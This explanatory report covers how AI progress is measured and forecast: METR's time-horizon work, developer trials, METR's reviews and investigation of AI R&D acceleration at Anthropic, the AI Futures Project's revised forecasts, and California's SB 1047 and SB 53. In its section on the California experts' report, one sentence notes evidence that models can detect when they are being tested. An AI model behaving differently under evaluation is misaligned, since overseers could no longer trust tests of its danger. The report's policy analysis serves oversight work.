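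So a time horizon means little unless the kind of task is specified. In March 2026, when METR's tasks gave a horizon of 16 hours or more, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tentatively put the 50% horizon for easily checked software tasks at between a month and several years. This estimate, from *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, assumes the AI has a budget similar to the cost of a human doing the same work.

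The figure is much lower for ordinary work inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks needing four to eight. Fitting METR's curve roughly to these numbers gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon, which has to be extrapolated to shorter tasks, rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16.

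Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI at 80% success, and nine minutes for Google. It concludes that AI is improving far more slowly at real work than METR's chart implies. At 50% success, though, OpenAI's figures have grown at nearly the pace of METR's trend. AI does worse at real work than on the benchmark, but whether it is also improving more slowly depends on how reliable it has to be before it is useful.

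### Trials with software developers

A time horizon describes what an AI can do alone. To find out how much AI speeds up the people who use it, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial of AI tools available from February to June 2025. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

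According to the summary reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, tasks took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of about 0.84. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. Becker and colleagues checked 20 features of their setting that might explain the slowdown, and thought it unlikely that the design of the experiment was the main cause. Still, the trial covered only 16 people working on code they knew very well, so it doesn't show that AI slowed down developers in general.

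METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. It produced the uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 that Lifland and colleagues weighed when choosing a starting value for their forecast. But METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) called the data an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping. Participants had to do some tasks without AI, and more developers were now unwilling to do that. Those who stayed away had probably gained the most from AI, so the measured uplift was probably too low.

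Recruiting more people of the same kind would not remove this bias. A randomised trial needs a comparison group that works without AI, and fewer developers will agree to take part as AI becomes more useful. METR's most rigorous method therefore became less reliable as the effect it was meant to measure grew.

Quicker methods avoid the problem but need stronger assumptions. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, examined what Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 implied about their research. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so research output need not rise as much as code output. Kwa (2026) found that every model tried gave a researcher uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone, provided that each line of code was as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the assumptions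 and the conclusion. An estimate like this can be ready soon after a company publishes a number, but it is reliable only if the assumption about the code holds.

### A review that arrived after the next model

METR also checks the arguments that AI companies make about their own models. One section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR published its review of that section on 8 May.

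METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also wrongly counted one missing answer as a "no". It overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dramatically, and so add to the danger, well before automating it completely.

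On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. METR had also seen material the public hadn't; its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

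So part of the check was waiting to see how the model behaved in use. That is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but METR had tested the stronger Mythos Preview in March, before publishing the review. The review's criticisms stayed useful longer than its verdict, because a better survey and an argument covering partial automation would improve a report on any later model.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

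METR's most thorough check was of partial automation. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It published the findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A large speed-up would have surprised them. Research usually gets harder as people use up the easier ideas, and progress in AI also depends on computing power, so a company would normally need far more of its other inputs to double its pace. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

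Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, forecasts, and data on headcount, code and spending on AI agents. METR also held about fifteen interviews on a wide range of subjects, excluding the most sensitive ones. Two of the Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring the speed-up met frequently with the METR team.

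Anthropic withheld information from METR in a few cases and, partway through, dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

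That interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations for the gap are that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

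Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They were less sure about tasks that are broader or harder to check, which the index hardly covers.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for a majority of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The 80% is the least certain of METR's main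 numbers because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the figure from a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. METR's first developer trial is another reason for doubt, since those developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

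METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. It found no sign that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in its latest view. The doubled pace describes the past year, so a forecast of still faster progress in 2027 has to assume that METR didn't miss a bottleneck.

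METR said it might have overstated the acceleration if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, or if gains on easily checked tasks don't carry over to other work. It might have understated the acceleration if some growth rates were still rising, or if further automation was about to increase them. Researchers at Anthropic said AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though they saw early signs that this was coming.

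Even with this much uncertainty, the investigation changed people's minds, and the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts after reading the report.

### What outsiders cannot check

Under the terms of the investigation, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether the findings depended on the missing parts. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the things METR saw but could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

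According to METR, Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential details that might help other companies develop AI faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a fuller explanation from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

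This is a serious argument, especially about bottlenecks, because forecasters need to know which apparent obstacles Anthropic has got past, and competitors would want to know the same thing. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep the details secret, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. Outsiders can't judge how much of the evidence was dangerous to publish without seeing it. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and points to OpenAI and Google, which have published success rates for their agents on real work. Those rates would help a competitor less than a description of new training methods, so the comparison supports publishing more, but not everything.

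Outsiders can't repeat METR's main calculation using only public models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at those models can argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. The unreleased models' scores rule that out. A careful analyst with public data could therefore reach a different conclusion from METR without making a mistake.

Anthropic's estimate agrees with METR's, but this adds little evidence because the two drew on much the same data. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor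 of 1.97.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because Anthropic had made a doubling of the pace one of its warning thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. After the November report, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. An estimate of 2 with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 can't settle whether the company has crossed the threshold.

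For now, most people have to decide how far to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic, but it received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. These disclosures are reassuring about METR's honesty, but they don't help anyone find errors in its analysis. A second evaluator with the same access could find them, and so could Congress if it subpoenaed the full report, as Mowshowitz wants. If Anthropic releases the models METR wrote about, outsiders will be able to test them and check at least the benchmark scores.

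### How long each measurement lasted

The table compares the time METR needed for each piece of work with how long the result stayed current.

| Measurement | Time to produce | When newer AI overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, version 1.1 | Ten months after the first version | After two months, when Mythos Preview reached the limit of the tasks |
| First developer trial | About five months, from February to July 2025 | Before publication, when Claude 4 came out |
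| Second developer trial | About six months, from August 2025 to early 2026 | It never gave a reliable figure |
| Review of Anthropic's February report | About three months after the report | Before publication, with Mythos Preview |
| Review of Anthropic's August report | Sixteen weeks after the date of the models it covers | Before publication, when Anthropic finished training two more models |
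| Investigation inside Anthropic | Twelve weeks, including one to publish | It describes October 2026, and Anthropic promised its own update within weeks |

METR did this work quickly by the standards of most research, and published it only a week after leaving Anthropic. But with a doubling time of 129 days, the time horizon grows by more than half in twelve weeks. Published estimates of Anthropic's acceleration also rose quickly, from at least 1.5 in the company's September report on Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in its report on Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 in METR's November estimate. The last increase came from adding newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

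By the time a planner gets a measurement of the latest model, a newer one will therefore usually be out. This delay matters most for decisions about a particular model, such as whether to release it, and much less for a government deciding whether to hire inspectors. In November 2026, such a government could use a rough estimate that the pace of progress at one leading company had doubled. Even if the true factor was 1.3 or 3, the government would have less time than the old trend suggested.

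Some findings last longer than the numbers. The 19% slowdown was out of date almost at once, but METR was still citing the difficulty of getting accurate self-reports ten months later, when it reviewed Anthropic's survey. The seven-month doubling time is also out of date, but people still measure AI by how long tasks take humans.

METR has tried to shorten the delay by making its assessments regular. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model, so it can negotiate access and develop its methods before it needs them. By August 2026, METR had also raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The money can pay for more staff and test tasks, but it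 can't shorten the time a person needs to complete a 59-hour task, and it doesn't give METR the right to publish its findings.

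## Nineteen months of revising one forecast

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier after METR's November report, but it had already changed them several times since *AI 2027*. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the group rebuilt its model, changed its preferred measure of progress and published four sets of new forecasts. The table lists the model's output separately from the forecasters' overall views, which also account for factors the model omits.

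| Date | Milestone | Model output | Forecasters' own medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman Coder | 2027 and 2028, from two methods with Lifland's inputs | Lifland 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2029 with Kokotajlo's inputs, late 2030 with Lifland's | Kokotajlo 2030, Lifland mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | not given separately | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
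| August 2026 | Automated Coder | about December 2027 with Kokotajlo's inputs | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method | All think it likely in 2027 |

The April update measures its changes from late 2029 and early 2032, slightly earlier than the December medians in the table.

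Because the milestones differ, Kokotajlo's forecasts for AGI are easier to compare over time. According to the AI Futures Project, his median was 2028 in April 2025, the end of 2029 in August 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026. In April 2026 it moved about a year and a half earlier. By November the forecasters gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, which probably puts Kokotajlo's median within a year of where it started. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2035 and then also moved earlier.

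### The December 2025 rebuild

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the model that replaced the one behind *AI 2027*. The new model first extends METR's time horizon trend until AI can take over coding. It then estimates how long AI would need to match the best human researcher's research taste, and how quickly AI could improve itself after that. In the model, growth in computing power and staff slows as companies reach limits on chips, energy and investment, while help from AI speeds up research.

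With every input at Lifland's median value, the old time horizon method gave a Superhuman Coder in January 2027 if doublings get easier, and in September 2028 if they don't. The new model gave December 2031, between three and five years later. The forecasters traced the five-year gap to four changes:

- AI speeds up research less before the milestone: about 2 years
- Computing power and staff grow more slowly: about 1 year
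- Experiments need computing power as well as researchers: about 1 year
- Other inputs have new values, mostly for the time horizon: about 1 year

Only about seven months of the five years came from new measurements, which showed 80% time horizons growing more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from thinking harder about how research works. For example, each software improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, but the old model had implied that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. The group could have corrected this in April 2025 without new data, but did not finish the work until December.

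Kokotajlo was uneasy about the result. Intuitively, he thought that coding automation could not be more than five years away, and that the events of *AI 2027* would happen in much the same order a year or two late. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong, went with the model and added a year, partly out of caution. Lifland added about a year and a half, mainly to allow for mistakes that nobody had found yet. In April 2025 he had forecast a later date for the Superhuman Coder than his model did for the same reason, and by December he was glad he had.

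If the November 2026 forecast is right, both forecasters made their December dates less accurate by adding time, and Kokotajlo would have done better to trust his intuition. That is weak evidence for trusting intuition in general, because Lifland's intuition favored later dates.

After the rebuild, the forecast date still depended on the shape of the curve. Replacing the accelerating exponential with a steady one, while keeping Kokotajlo's other inputs the same, moved the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. Setting the doubling time to about four months, in line with the most recent models, brought it back to 2030.

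### From time horizons to coding uplift

In December Kokotajlo had listed developments that would shorten his timelines, including benchmark trends continuing at the same pace and AI revenue at least quadrupling in 2026. He thought the trends would more likely slow within a year or two. By April they had not slowed, and the AI Futures Project cited METR's revised trend, results from three new models, and annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

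Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noticed that Lifland's figure in December had been 125 years, more than 40 times Kokotajlo's earlier figure. Both forecasters were extending the same trend, and they could not determine from METR's data which target was right.

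In August the group therefore gave most weight to coding uplift. Kokotajlo expected it to grow from 2 to 20, which takes about 4.25 doublings of (uplift − 1). He used a doubling time of five months, which puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028. A doubling time of three and a half months would move it to November 2027, 15 months after the forecast.

The shorter doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of their own uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. This means (uplift − 1) grew twelvefold, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. But the second survey came after Claude Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Lifland and colleagues corrected for this by treating the model as if it had arrived when the trend would have reached its level, which lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months.

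Staff probably overrate how much AI helps them. But if they always overstate (uplift − 1) by the same factor, the error doesn't change the doubling time. Kokotajlo chose five months mainly out of respect for Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought progress felt slower than the surveys implied.

The switch to uplift made the forecast much less sensitive to the choice of target. Using the group's full-model uplift of 32 for the Automated Coder, instead of 20, adds only three and a half months to the calculation. By contrast, raising a time-horizon target from three years to 125 years adds more than five doublings, or about 21 months at four months each.

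The forecasters also tried extrapolating the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods all gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would give, so the agreement made him slightly more confident.

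The agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. One person had chosen the inputs for all three methods, and the group acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced those choices. All three methods also fed into the same model of how AI speeds up research, so an error in that model would not have shown up as a difference between their results.

### The November surprise

A reader of the December model had asked whether anyone could test it before an Automated Coder arrived or 2031 ended. METR's November report provided a much earlier test, which the model failed. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold AI speed-up at Anthropic. That fits METR's estimates that the pace had doubled and that AI's share was 80%, if the share applies to the exponent (2^0.8 is about 1.7). Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive, the probability of a speed-up that large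 was below 4%.

A result like that should shift a lot of belief to rival models. Suppose that in August someone thought Kokotajlo's version was 90% likely to be roughly right, and gave the other 10% to a faster model under which such a speed-up by November had a 40% chance. Multiplying each belief by the chance of the result under that model gives 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 for Kokotajlo's version and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for the faster one. The faster model would then be about 53% likely, up from 10%.

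The size of the surprise depends on METR's estimates. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. If the pace of progress had risen by only 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation would put AI's contribution at about 1.2, the value the forecasters assumed for May in one of their runs.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

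| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| AI's contribution to research keeps growing faster relative to its benchmark scores | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's record of how much research AI does, extended | late 2027 |
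| Staff's estimates of their own uplift, extended | mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the least trustworthy, because it comes from a small set of unusual runs in a model that had just failed a test. When the forecasters kept only runs that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. The simpler methods are more persuasive, because most of them only need recent trends to continue for about another year, without further acceleration.

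Lifland's own median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given it even odds of arriving before 2029. The group tried changing its model's inputs and structure to find what had gone wrong, but reached no firm conclusion.

It published anyway, five days after METR. Lifland and colleagues warned that the modelling might contain errors and asked readers for corrections, though they thought any errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. In the same post they called for an industry-wide pause in frontier AI development, followed by an international agreement.

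The group's update for the second quarter came out on 16 August, late partly because the forecasters had been busy with a post on American regulation and with *AI 2040: Plan A*, their proposal for a managed international slowdown. This was the reverse of Ma's worry that modelling would take time away from action. The delay probably did little harm, since the new dates for the Automated Coder were only about half a year earlier than the old ones. A longer delay in November could have used up a noticeable share of the time the forecasters thought was left.

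Mowshowitz thought the revision was in the right direction but should have come months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for some time, and he saw no reason to wait for METR to confirm it. The AI Futures Project had noted in April that researchers it respected at AI companies expected automated research sooner than the group did, but it gave their views little weight. That was a reasonable precaution because the researchers had a stake in the answer, but it probably made the group slower to recognize the acceleration.

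Mowshowitz also worried that some people were overreacting, and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Naam disagreed more strongly, citing OpenAI's slow gains on real work, measured at an 80% success rate. That evidence counts more against AI soon replacing most workers than against METR's estimate for well-specified research tasks.

### Grading the original story

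*AI 2027* contained dated predictions, so the group could also compare the story with events. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo rated the pace of each measurable prediction, where 1 means that events kept up with the story and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. Averaging over categories of prediction gave the headline figure of about 65%, averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%.

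The individual results varied even more. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, were forecast to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%.

The same AI progress, measured by METR's 80% time horizon, was 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model and 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph that the group had publicised.

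The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI was speeding up research on AI software. It was low mostly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the story. By November they put a closely related quantity, AI's contribution to the overall pace of progress, five months ahead of the story. AI had improved in the meantime, but the group also had much better evidence than the guesses it had relied on in February.

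In August the forecasters dropped some old predictions, added newer ones and estimated the pace at 70% to 90%. Their biggest miss was on a survey measure of how much the public thought about AI. Kokotajlo accepted that they should perhaps have left it out, because public attention has little bearing on how fast AI improves. Without it, the estimate would have been higher.

An outside assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), sounded much more favourable. It judged that everything the story had predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, and called the delay a matter of weeks. But the story was only about six months old by then. If events took six months to cover five months of the story, they moved at about 83% of the predicted pace, close to the median in Lifland and Kokotajlo's own grading.

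The choice of measure has a modest effect on the date. At 75% of the story's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Both dates assume the rest of the story is right. The predictions graded so far come from its early chapters, in which AI improves fairly steadily, so good scores on them are only weak evidence that AI will then leap to superintelligence within a year.

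### Whether the advice changed

The AI Futures Project never reversed its recommendations when it revised its forecast. In January 2026, when its predicted dates were at their latest, it restated its April 2025 view that AGI and superintelligence might come soon, that nobody could name the year with confidence, and that people should prepare. It then wrote its plan for an international slowdown while Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was still around 2030, and in November it wanted the slowdown to happen sooner.

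Lifland (2026) explains this position in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk from superintelligence very small. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so a slowdown probably needs an international agreement. A pause now would buy time and show China that America was serious. If talks failed and China was set on racing, American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing.

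This argument depends mainly on how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. Someone who accepts Lifland's date could still reject the pause if they think the safety problem is nearly solved. Those who share his view of the problem would want an agreement whether the date was 2028 or 2032, though the date affects how soon negotiators have to start. The November post added another reason for urgency, that China could probably steal the method for training a Superhuman AI Researcher if an American company developed one soon.

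Other planners could have ignored most of the revisions too. The government in the emergency-programme example acts if the probability of short timelines is above 15%. If "short" means an Automated Coder before 2030, even Lifland's December 2025 forecast, the most cautious in the table, implied a probability of roughly 30%. The government would have started the programme in April 2025 and had no reason to stop.

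A student with a higher threshold would have had a harder time. Suppose the student had decided to leave university for AI safety work if Kokotajlo thought AGI would more likely than not arrive before 2030. That condition held in April 2025, failed by November and held again the following April. A student who acted on each update would have dropped out, gone back and dropped out again within a year.

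The better model was more useful for comparing policies. In August the forecasters began to simulate the leading company's training runs, partly to estimate the effect of limits on computing power. In December 2026 Lifland used the model to assess a proposed rule that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger AI to help develop the next one. On generous assumptions, the rule would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

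These figures come from a model with a known failure, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. But the rule would have to be many times as effective as the model suggests to gain the years he thinks are necessary. A legislator can learn that from a rough model without knowing the date of any milestone.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI could shorten some of this work, because it now forecasts about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a planner would need past scores to know which bots to use.

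Other contests had similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and two others finished in the top five, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

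Speed is the main advantage of AI forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) estimates that an AI can do in half an hour research and analysis that would take a person a week. For a question about an Ethiopian election, one bot read the official results in Amharic. These systems still make mistakes with probability and are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

An AI this fast could take over much of the checking that the AI Futures Project skipped or did slowly. Running the original *AI 2027* model backwards, which would have exposed its nine-month error, is a well-defined job with a clear answer. So is testing which of a model's inputs change the forecast date most. But AI can't make the data a forecast needs arrive sooner. The November revision took five days, after METR had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, so faster modelling could have saved less than a week.

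Success on short-term questions also doesn't show that an AI's forecast for 2032 is any good. The Metaculus questions produce hundreds of results within a few months, while a forecast of the Automated Coder produces only one, when it arrives. Forecasters also get less accurate the further ahead they predict. A 2015 study described by Hindustan Times found that elite forecasters were as reliable about events 300 days away as ordinary ones were about events 60 days away, which is a large advantage but was measured over less than a year.

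Bots do well by reading widely and working out how often similar things have happened. Nobody has automated AI research, so there is no such record for this question, and the answer depends on judgements such as whether each doubling of ability will be easier than the last.

Developers can practise on past events by giving a bot only the information available before each event and scoring its forecast. This works for recent events that are absent from the underlying model's training data. To practise ten-year forecasts, they would need a question from 2016 and a model trained on nothing later, but the training data of today's models covers the decade since.

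Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that scores like these only rank forecasters against one another, since a perfect record on easy questions doesn't prove skill. Matching the superforecasters therefore shows only that a bot is as good as they are, and in 2022 they badly underestimated how much companies would spend on training AI.

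## California: a safety law vetoed, then a law to gather evidence

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast within five days of METR's November report, but legislatures are much slower. In 2024 the California legislature took nearly seven months to pass Senate Bill 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risks from AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly for lack of evidence, and asked a group of experts to study the subject. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a weaker law, SB 53, which mainly requires AI companies to disclose how they handle the dangers of their models.

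### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune (adapt by further training), The Verge reported. Developers would have had to describe how they tested for disasters such as a cyberattack or a pandemic, and put safeguards in place. They would also have needed to be able to switch off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thought most of this amounted to having, disclosing and following a safety policy.

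In August, on advice from industry, Wiener removed a proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury from the bill. According to Bustamante, the Assembly then passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9.

Newsom (2024) gave several reasons for the veto, mostly about the bill's design. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it might give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model and would have applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions. A better forecast of AI progress would not have answered either objection.

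One reason did concern missing evidence. Newsom would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. In effect, he wanted a study of where AI was heading before the state imposed binding rules on its developers. He pointed to work under way at the US AI Safety Institute and in his own agencies. He also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe to act, and said that in the previous month he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks.

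Newsom did not apply this standard to his own warning about smaller models, which was also a forecast but came with no trajectory analysis. Wiener replied in a California State Senate press release that some of the world's leading AI experts had helped write the bill, and he rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. He added that without the bill, companies would be bound only by their own voluntary commitments, which nobody could enforce.

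### What the experts found

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley led Newsom's working group. It published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any particular bill but argued against waiting for harm to occur. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. They wanted legislators to use simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as records of past harm.

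One of their comparisons was with the early internet, which followed the pattern Collingridge described. Researchers had warned about its security by the 1970s, when it linked a small, trusted community. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines online, and within a day it had disabled or slowed 5–10% of them. The authorities prosecuted the student but left the underlying weaknesses in place, and by the time businesses depended on the network, it was too late to rebuild its foundations.

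Bommasani and colleagues also listed what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological weapons, and Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks. There was also new evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them, which could make tests understate the danger.

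Even so, the working group could not provide the analysis of AI's trajectory that Newsom had asked for. Experts still disagreed about whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and there was some evidence for each view. Some thought the worst risks were decades away, while others thought they could arrive within months. Much of the new evidence came from companies' own publications, so California would have had it even if Newsom had signed SB 1047.

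The nine months of study were more useful for designing a law than for forecasting. The working group identified what outsiders did not know about AI companies and suggested learning it through published safety information, outside evaluations, whistleblower protections and an incident reporting system.

### What SB 53 makes companies disclose

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the law as the first state law specifically aimed at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

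SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, roughly 300 times the number used to train GPT-3. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The table lists the main duties in the enacted text, as reproduced in *SB 53* by the legislation tracker GovBuddy.

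| What the company must produce | Which developers | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk | Large | Reviewed at least yearly, with major changes published within 30 days | The public |
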